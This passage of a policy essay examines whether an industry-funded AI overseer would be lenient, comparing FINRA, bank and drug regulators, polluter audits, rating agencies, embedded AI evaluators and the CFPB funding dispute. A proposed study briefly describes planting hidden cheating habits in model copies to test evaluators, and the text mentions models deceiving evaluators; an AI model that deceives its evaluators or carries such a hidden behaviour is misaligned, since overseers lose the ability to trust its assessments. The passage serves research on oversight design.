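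Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety organisation LawZero, objects to the voluntary start that Hassabis proposes. He understands the practical reasons for it, but wants a clear timetable for making participation compulsory and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. A voluntary start would also make the overseer's funding unreliable. If one of the five developers in the earlier example left after a bad test result, the overseer would lose $20 million, or the other four would have to pay $25 million each instead of $20 million.

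### Public seats and public supervision

Supporters reply that careful design can keep developers from controlling the body. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, and suggested winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Finding enough independent members would be hard, because many leading AI researchers have worked for developers, advised them or invested in them. The board's independence also depends on who appoints its members. At FINRA, industry governors vote on who fills the public seats. An AI body could leave those appointments to its federal supervisor, though this would give the administration in office more influence.

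FINRA's ten industry governors are drawn from about 3,200 firms, so most firms have nobody on the board. If an AI overseer had the same board structure in an industry of five developers, each developer could have two seats, and every company under examination would help set the examiners' budget. A law could give developers fewer seats, or bar the people who hold them from voting on the budget and on the examination of any particular model.

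Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who defends the idea in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), admits that having so few members makes capture a more serious worry. He would keep members from deciding which companies the body covers. A federal agency could approve, reject or rewrite the body's binding rules, and would review serious penalties before they took effect. Hoefer suggests the Commerce Department, which has some experience of testing models through CAISI. The law would expire after five years, so the body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers.

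Hoefer sees industry assessments as a way to pay for evaluators and equipment without depending on annual appropriations. But the agency that supervises the industry-funded body would probably still depend on appropriations. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, relies on money that Congress approves each year, and it lost many of its employees in 2025. An administration that wanted weaker AI oversight could cut the supervising agency's staff without touching the private body's income.

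### Would the courts allow it?

FINRA's legal position has become less certain since October 2022, when the brokerage firm Alpine Securities and another firm sued it. Alpine also asked the courts to stop a fast-track proceeding in which FINRA was trying to expel it. Alpine argues that if FINRA exercises government power, the president should be able to appoint and remove its board members and hearing officers, and the firms it prosecutes should have the same constitutional rights as in a government case. If FINRA is private, Alpine argues, the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it the power to enforce federal law. Under that doctrine, courts let private bodies help with regulation only if public officials keep the final say.

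A federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a partial victory in November 2024. It ruled two to one that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025). Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a later appeal might have come too late. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, the dissenting judge, Justin Walker, thought FINRA used significant government power without enough SEC review throughout its proceedings, and would have stopped the one against Alpine completely.

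The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. FINRA dropped the fast-track proceeding and changed its rules. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She found that FINRA is a private organisation not subject to the constitutional rules on appointing officials, and that it is sufficiently subordinate to the SEC.

Howell did not decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that firms would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court. Howell noted that a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court. If the SEC or the court agreed that the firm should have had a jury, "the sanction may simply be reversed" (quoted in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). Alpine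 has appealed Howell's ruling.

Other lawyers hope the courts will go much further. Morgan (2026), writing for the free-market Washington Legal Foundation in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its leaders were not appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers, and that an AI version would have the same defect. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, raises concerns about jury trials and judicial power at FINRA, the audit regulator PCAOB and the authority that polices horse racing.

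If Morgan's argument won, Congress could preserve an AI body and its industry funding by having the president or a department head appoint the body's leaders. But if the president could also dismiss those leaders at will, the funding would do little to protect them from political pressure.

Even the narrower 2024 ruling could cause problems for an AI body. The SEC must review an expulsion before it takes effect, so the brokerage firm stays in business while it waits. If the same rule applied to an AI body, a developer whose dangerous model had failed the body's assessment might be able to release it before a federal agency had looked at the decision. Congress could prevent this by requiring the agency to approve a model before release, or by setting a short deadline for review and imposing temporary safeguards until then.

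Kevin Frazier's 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, presents a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Frazier doubts the government's capacity to evaluate frontier models and argues that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the American government. Frazier nevertheless calls the case incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

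The Cato Institute's post explains that those barriers are hard to get around because closer federal control, which makes a private regulator safer in court, also brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It therefore proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that already knows the evaluator's field. One might study cyberattacks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another biological risks under the health department. They would test models and recommend changes. A federal agency would either make any decision to fine a developer or block a release itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

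This arrangement would probably be easier to defend in court, but it would need two sources of money. Developers could pay the private evaluators. The agencies would still need their own experts to judge whether the evaluators were right, and their own lawyers to defend a decision to block a model. Congress would have to fund these staff through appropriations or let the agencies charge a levy.

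## Does payment by the firms make overseers lenient?

People who say industry money corrupts a watchdog may mean any of three arrangements. A firm may have to pay whether or not it likes the watchdog, as with a levy. A firm may be free to take its money to a rival watchdog. Or the industry may pay in return for the watchdog meeting agreed performance targets, such as making decisions by a deadline.

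Suppose a developer pays $20 million of an overseer's $100 million budget, and the overseer's examiners start to doubt that the developer's new model is safe. If payment is compulsory and there is only one overseer, the developer will owe the same $20 million next year whatever the examiners decide. If the developer can hire someone else, an unwelcome finding could cost the overseer a fifth of its income. If the overseer has promised the industry a decision within 30 days, an unwelcome finding would not reduce its income, but an examiner who still has doubts on day 29 is under pressure to drop them.

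Research on banks, medicines and auditors has produced good evidence on the second and third arrangements, but surprisingly little on the first, which a levy would use.

### Banks that can change supervisors

An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter. National banks answer to the OCC. State banks answer to their state's banking department and to either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Until 2011, a lender that specialised in mortgages could choose the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) instead. The OCC, the OTS and most state departments were funded by charges on the banks they supervised, so they lost a bank's fees when it switched to another supervisor's charter.

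Critics of industry funding cite the OTS more than any other case. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the agency supervised Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender with about $300 billion of assets that supplied 12 to 15 percent of its revenue. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the agency did little to make it correct them. The OTS also obstructed the FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits and wanted to examine it more closely. In an email, the OTS's director called Washington Mutual "my largest constituent". The bank collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

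In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, left the OCC for the OTS. The OTS gained a large new source of fees just as the mortgage market was starting to fail.

The OTS examiners at Washington Mutual found the problems, but their managers failed to act. We can't tell from one agency's failure whether the managers feared losing the bank's fees, feared losing the bank to the OCC, or believed in light supervision, as many officials did at the time. The Federal Reserve did not depend on fees from the banks it supervised, and it still failed to prevent the troubles at Citigroup, which needed a government rescue. Congress abolished the OTS, which left the industry with one fewer supervisor to choose from, but gave most of its work to the OCC, which also charges banks fees.

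*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), a much larger study, compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. The two kinds of examiner take turns at many state banks, on a schedule the banks can't influence. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion of assets and a rating of 3 or better, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that the results held when they included weaker banks too.

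Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans while federal examiners were in charge, and banks failed more often in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal examiners.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve don't bill state banks for these examinations. State departments usually do charge them, and can lose banks that switch to a national charter. The gap therefore fits the theory that fees and competition make supervisors lenient. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences. In the later version, they attributed the differences mainly to the greater weight that state examiners put on the local economy, and partly to differences in resources.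 They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job.

The study is strong evidence that two supervisors can apply the same rules differently, but weak evidence that payment by the firms is the reason. A state official who worries that a strict rating will cut lending in a struggling town would be lenient even if taxpayers paid for all supervision.

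*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) looks at fees more directly. Its theory is that a regulator short of money will be more lenient with the banks that pay it most. Being strict may reduce the regulator's income even if no bank leaves, because the fee depends on a bank's assets, and a bank that has to hold more capital may shrink.

The effect of fees on leniency is hard to test because banks that pay high fees are also larger and differ from small ones in many other ways. Kisin and Manela therefore used fee differences that came from the regulators' fee schedules, not from the banks' condition. They found that banks that paid higher fees were supervised more leniently and took on more debt and riskier assets.

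This is the best evidence that fees matter in themselves, and it should worry supporters of a levy. But it is a working paper, and it infers leniency partly from what the banks did, since an outsider can't observe how hard an examiner pressed them. The banks could also change supervisors, so the result may reflect a regulator's fear of losing a large payer. An AI developer with only one possible overseer couldn't threaten to leave.

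Studies of banks that switched supervisors reach different conclusions. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that supervisors gave incoming banks better ratings than similar banks already under their supervision, as one would expect if supervisors were competing for fees. Richard Rosen's 2003 study *Is Three a Crowd?* was more favourable to competition. It found that banks often switched because their business had changed, and saw little sign that supervisors were generally competing to be lenient. Both may be right, because a bank can have a good reason to switch and still get a generous rating from its new supervisor.

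### Drug fees and the deadlines that came with them

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can't choose a more lenient agency. Since 1992 it has also had to pay the FDA to review its application. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Companies also pay yearly fees for medicines already on the market.

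The fees that drug companies pay the FDA resemble a levy, but the companies negotiated review deadlines in return. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA agreed to meet the deadline for a set share of applications, usually 90 percent. The usual deadline for an ordinary application was 12 months at first and later 10, while drugs that promised a major advance had a deadline of 6 months. The FDA renegotiates its goals with the industry every five years, and Congress then has to renew the fees.

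GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. In 2003, Daniel Carpenter, who later helped write the strict test of capture described earlier, and three colleagues found that approvals became faster as the FDA's staff grew, and that the source of the money made little difference. If that is right, Congress could have sped up approvals just as much by paying for the extra staff with taxes.

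The deadlines seem to have had a separate effect. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn showed that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. They compared those drugs with drugs the FDA approved at any other time.

| Problem after approval | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
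| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1 in 100 of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 5 in 100 of the deadline drugs were withdrawn. The confidence intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff objected that the data contained errors and that correcting them weakened the link. Carpenter and his colleagues revised the data but stood by the main finding, and a 2012 paper by Carpenter and different co-authors reported a similar pattern.

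Haste is a better explanation than the difficulty of the drugs, though not the only possible one. If difficult drugs were approved near the deadline because they take longer to review, the hardest cases should miss it, and those drugs are in the comparison group. The deadline requires only a decision, so a reviewer with doubts can meet it by refusing the drug or asking for more data. But approval settles the matter for the time being, without the argument with the company that refusal invites.

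Attempts to measure the whole system's effect on safety have given mixed results:

- GAO found in 2002 that the FDA had approved drugs that later left the market for safety reasons at nearly the same rate before and after the fees began, 3.1 percent and 3.5 percent.
- Frank and colleagues found in 2014 that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a boxed warning or left the market within 16 years, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it.
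- Two studies from 2008 used reports of serious side effects and reached opposite conclusions. Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more harm, but Grabowski and Wang found no such link once they had allowed for differences between drugs.

Before-and-after comparisons can't carry much weight here. Companies developed different kinds of drugs after 1992, and doctors and regulators became better at detecting harm.

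Faster approval also saves lives when a drug works. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs that later left the market was 56,000. Even if the deadlines caused some bad approvals, patients could still have gained more years than they lost.

That calculation may not apply to AI. Some patients die when a cancer drug is delayed, but when a new model is delayed by a month, people usually just keep using the previous one. Wrongly approving a model could also do far more damage than wrongly approving a drug, because a company can't recall a model that somebody has copied.

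The bargain has affected what the FDA does as well as how quickly it works. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the industry's fees on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring them after they went on sale. An AI overseer with a similar agreement could end up with plenty of staff to test models before release and hardly any to investigate accidents afterwards.

The current fee agreement expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its recommendations for the next one by January 15 of that year. If Congress doesn't renew the fees in time, the FDA can't keep paying many of its reviewers. When earlier renewals ran late, agency leaders warned staff of possible layoffs. Both sides know the agency needs a deal, so the companies don't need to make threats.

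Lawmakers designing an AI levy should therefore keep the testing deadline out of the negotiations over money. The law could set the testing period, perhaps at the 30 days Hassabis suggested, let the overseer extend it when examiners record a specific doubt, and make the levy permanent. The overseer could also publish the day it cleared each model. If decisions were spread evenly over 30 days, a tenth would fall in the last three days, so if half did, someone should re-examine the models cleared in those days.

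### When the firm hires its own examiner

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to have private auditors check their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

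Their two-year experiment involved 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

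Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would place them to please a client without attracting attention.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the factory had not hired them, so the problem was the terms of the job rather than a few dishonest auditors.

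This is the strongest study in the debate because it assigned factories to audit systems at random, but it can't separate the effects of the four changes. An auditor who expects a technician to repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest even if the factory is paying, and the fixed fee was high enough to cover careful work. The experiment shows that the package works and that taking the choice of auditor away from the factory is a sensible part of it. It does not count against a levy, because a compulsory charge on factories could fund the central pool without giving auditors any more reason to please a particular factory.

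Smoke is also easier to check than an AI model. Two technicians with working instruments should get almost the same reading from one chimney, but two capable evaluators can disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceiving them. Repeat tests would therefore catch fewer false reports in AI, so it matters more to set the right incentives at the start.

Some evidence from company audits points the other way. American companies choose and pay their auditors, who must give a warning if they seriously doubt that a company will survive another year. In a 2002 study of financially distressed companies, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned high fees from a client, including fees for consulting and other extra work, were no less likely to give this warning. The researchers suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a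 client.

The study compares companies that differ in many ways, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. But it suggests that payment by the client is less dangerous when auditors can expect to be sued for keeping quiet. AI evaluators face hardly any such liability yet. They also work for very few developers, so losing one client would hurt them far more than it would hurt a large accounting firm.

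Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, a 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated among bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

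Unlike firms that must pay a levy, issuers could choose which rating agencies to hire, and competition for their business seems to have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a 2011 paper. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less useful for predicting which companies would default. Agencies that compete for business from the companies they rate can please those customers by judging them more leniently.

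The Senate investigation of the financial crisis, which examined the OTS, also found that more than 90 percent of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk. Payment by issuers doesn't fully explain the downgrades, because bad models and overconfidence also contributed.

In 2010, US senators proposed a remedy much like Gujarat's. A board would have assigned rating agencies to complex securities, so the issuer would still have paid but could no longer have chosen the agency. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC reported in 2012 without adopting it.

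### Who pays, chooses and edits the AI evaluators

AI developers have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic now has one evaluator that it pays and another that it does not. In September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

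*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the evaluator, Accenture, directly, but said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator that depends on a company's product in its own business has another reason to stay on good terms with that company.

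This is the AI arrangement most like credit ratings, because the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator. The developer-hired verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness. There is enough money for a better arrangement. One billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, twice the budget of the imaginary overseer. Anthropic could pay the same sum into a pool and let somebody else pick the evaluator.

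METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It raises its own money, and announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. In October it placed six people at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace.

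Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Gifts deserve the same scrutiny, because a nonprofit that relied on a donor whose fortune consisted of shares in one developer would have a financial interest in that developer even if it never charged the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

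| Evaluator | Who pays | Who can limit the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard exists for how embedded evaluators report |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from money it raises | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

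The developer chose the evaluator in every case. OpenAI must also approve each staff member Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer could probably use one of them to keep out a tough examiner.

The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report before it knows how much access it will get for the second. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it can't do this work without access, which gives OpenAI much the same leverage as a paying client would have.

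Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded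 Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the restrictions on its work as essential to the agreement.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is the least like an inspector. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contract. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which would need to cover takeovers as well as jobs.

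METR's published work gives some idea of how an unpaid evaluator behaves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of how far AI was speeding up its own research, and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

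METR deserves some credit for independence, because a timid evaluator would not have published either criticism. But the criticisms had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic, because METR has no power to delay a model and agreed with the company on the main question in November. An evaluator might behave differently if its report could stop a product worth billions of dollars.

Redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether an overseer has been lenient. METR also carried out its own assessment at Anthropic, and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason,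 and METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still can't tell whether that evidence would have justified a harsher conclusion.

Similarly, the companies that took part in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A public overseer would also have to protect trade secrets, but the overseer or a court would decide what counted as one.

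### The evidence that would settle it

Researchers could repeat the Gujarat experiment in AI, although there are far fewer developers than factories. Each new model would go to two evaluators, one that the developer chose and paid, and another that a public body assigned at random and paid from a pool. Both would need the same access and time. If some evaluators worked in both roles, researchers could check whether they reported differently depending on who hired them.

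Disagreement alone wouldn't show which evaluator was right. Researchers could find out by planting known faults in special copies of the models, such as a hidden habit of cheating on one kind of task, and counting how many each evaluator reported. If evaluators chosen by developers reported 60 percent of the faults and assigned evaluators reported 80 percent, about 80 planted faults for each group (eight in each of ten models) would usually be enough to detect the difference. The study would need more than that, because faults in models from the same developer are not independent.

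This would be a good test of the freedom to choose a regulator, but it would provide little evidence about a levy. To test a levy, researchers need a regulator whose funding changed while its powers and the firms under it stayed the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be the best candidate. In 1990 Congress passed a law that raised the share of the commission's budget paid by licensees from less than half to nearly all, starting in fiscal year 1991. Reactor owners could not switch to another regulator before or after the change, and Congress still voted on the budget. If inspectors became less likely after the change to cite the owners who paid the most, that would be evidence against a levy. Researchers would have to allow for improvements in the reactors, which could also reduce violations.

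Researchers may soon be able to compare AI overseers with different funding, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners. If New York's office goes ahead with a levy on developers while CAISI continues to rely on Congress, both may examine some of the same models. The two bodies would also differ in their powers and staff, so a gap between their findings would not by itself show that funding affected leniency.

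All of these tests require somebody to see what the evaluators saw. Transluce will give its complete findings on OpenAI to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to anyone outside the organisation. Evaluators could also deposit their unredacted reports with a public body, which would open them to approved researchers after about two years, when the information would be less useful to rivals. Researchers could then compare each evaluator's warnings with the incidents that followed, and see whether evaluators hired by developers missed more incidents than others did.

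## Does money outside the annual budget keep politicians out?

Supporters of a levy or an endowment expect it to protect an AI overseer from politicians. The best test is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices how American lenders treat their customers. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave it a share of the Federal Reserve's earnings so that later Congresses could not underfund it through the annual budget. The bureau came closest to running out of money in 2025, when its acting director refused to request funds.

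### How the bureau gets its money

Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs and requests it from the Federal Reserve, which must pay it, up to a yearly cap. The appropriations committees in Congress cannot review the money, and the director doesn't need the White House budget office to approve the bureau's financial plans. The Federal Reserve has never turned down a request, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025).

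Congress originally set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labour costs. In fiscal year 2025 that came to about $823 million. The bureau can keep what it doesn't spend, and a director who needs more than the cap has to ask Congress.

Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule on appropriations, but the Supreme Court rejected that by seven votes to two in 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, defined an appropriation as a law that authorises spending from a named source for named purposes, and the 2010 law names both. The lenders wanted the court to require more, such as a time limit or a sum fixed by Congress. Thomas replied that the earliest Congresses had often set only a maximum sum, and had let customs and postal officials be funded from the money they collected.

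Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, thought this definition was so loose that Congress could let an agency take as much money as it liked from any named source forever. He found no historical precedent for a powerful regulator that, like the bureau, chose its own budget, needed no renewal of its funding and could keep and invest its surplus. He made an exception for the Federal Reserve, calling it a "special arrangement sanctioned by history", a phrase the Supreme Court later quoted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

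Under Thomas's definition, Congress could give an AI overseer a permanent levy as long as the law named the payers and the purpose. But both justices asked whether Congress had kept enough control over the bureau, and neither had to consider a director who wanted the bureau to have no money.

### The director who would not ask

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's director and soon put Russell Vought in charge. Vought already ran the White House's Office of Management and Budget, whose influence over the bureau the funding law was meant to limit. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had $711.6 million. He also told the staff to stop work.

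The employees' union and several non-profit groups sued. Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that the bureau's leaders were trying to shut it down, and in March she ordered them to keep it running until the case was over. In April the leaders tried to dismiss nearly 90 percent of the staff, and the courts blocked that too.

Congress then lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent in a large tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. On that year's figures, the cap fell from $823 million to about $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed lowering it to zero, using a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a zero cap broke the procedure's rules. The CFPB later used the lower cap to justify a new layoff plan, which would have left 50 people in an enforcement division that had 137.

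Jackson's order still stood, so Vought needed another way to stop the work. The law funds the bureau from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, which had been losing money since 2022. Vought asked Justice Department lawyers what that phrase meant. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025) concluded that earnings are profits, which it calculated by subtracting the Federal Reserve's interest costs from its revenue. On that reading, the Federal Reserve had no earnings to give the bureau, which would have to ask Congress for an appropriation.

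Whether the imaginary central bank described earlier can pay a regulator depends on the definition of earnings. The bank earned 100 billion a year on its bonds and paid 135 billion in interest to commercial banks. If earnings are revenue, it has 100 billion available to pay the regulator. If earnings are what remains after interest, as the Justice Department reads the term, the bank is 35 billion short and can pay the regulator nothing.

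This theory began as a defence for companies that the bureau was suing. In 2024 several of them argued in court that the bureau's funding had run out, building on articles by Hal Scott, a retired Harvard law professor. The bureau opposed this argument at first but adopted it under Vought.

The Justice Department had some good arguments. Several dictionaries define earnings as what remains after costs, and the Supreme Court had mentioned in passing in 2024 that the bureau drew on surplus funds that would otherwise go to the Treasury. But subtracting only interest produces a figure that is neither revenue nor profit in the usual sense. The bureau had also pointed out in 2024 that the Federal Reserve Act uses a different term, "net earnings", and that Congress had wanted the bureau to have stable funding. The Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau while the Fed was running losses.

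In November 2025 the government told Jackson that the bureau expected to run out of money early the next year. She ruled on December 30 that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns, and that the bureau's refusal to ask for money violated her order. She also objected to the government calling the shortage a "lapse" in funding, since the bureau's own leaders had caused it on purpose.

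Vought gave in and asked for $145 million, enough to last through March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026). The Federal Reserve had probably started making money again by then, so even if his theory was correct, it might no longer have justified refusing to ask. A law firm suggested this was one reason he didn't appeal, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

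Two more judges have since rejected the theory. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that the director must request funds and may not decide alone whether the Federal Reserve has enough earnings, according to Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026). In September a court in Oregon sided with a coalition of state attorneys general, holding that refusing to request funds was unlawful and violated the separation of powers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). Some lawyers still disagree. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that Judge Jackson's reading creates a needless constitutional problem by letting the bureau draw on a central bank that is losing money.

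The dispute over job cuts has also eased. In June the federal appeals court in Washington stopped the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes the outcome more cautiously, as sending the plan to a district judge for review. In July the bureau and its union agreed to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump's nominee has told senators he has an "open mind" about staffing.

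Before his term ended on August 1, Vought urged the House to restrict the bureau's funding and powers further. Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over as acting director and was still in charge in late September. The bureau has money again, but its cap is much lower, and its future size depends largely on whom the Senate confirms as director.

### A cap but no minimum

The courts have ordered the director to ask for money, but the law lets the director decide how much the bureau needs. In November 2025 Vought estimated that it needed about $280 million for fiscal year 2026. In a footnote to the same letter, he estimated that running it at the level Jackson's order required would cost $677 million. Jackson noted that nobody had explained the difference. The $280 million is well below even the new cap, and the law sets no minimum.

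Having money also doesn't guarantee that an agency can do its work. Many of the bureau's employees spent long periods on administrative leave while the case went on, because their managers would not let them work. Jackson observed that the ban on White House control of the bureau's budget offered "little independence" when the White House budget director was running the bureau.

A levy could make this problem worse. Suppose a president who wants a weak AI overseer appoints a head who spends $30 million a year instead of $100 million. If the levy covers only actual costs, the bill for each of the five developers falls from $20 million to $6 million. They get fewer inspections and save $14 million each, so they have two reasons to lobby for that appointment.

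The law could remove the second reason by fixing the levy for several years and putting any unspent money into the overseer's reserve. It could also require a minimum number of tests and have the money paid automatically, without a request. Even then, a head who disliked the overseer's work could still assign its weakest examiners to the most important models.

### Staff cuts at agencies that charge fees

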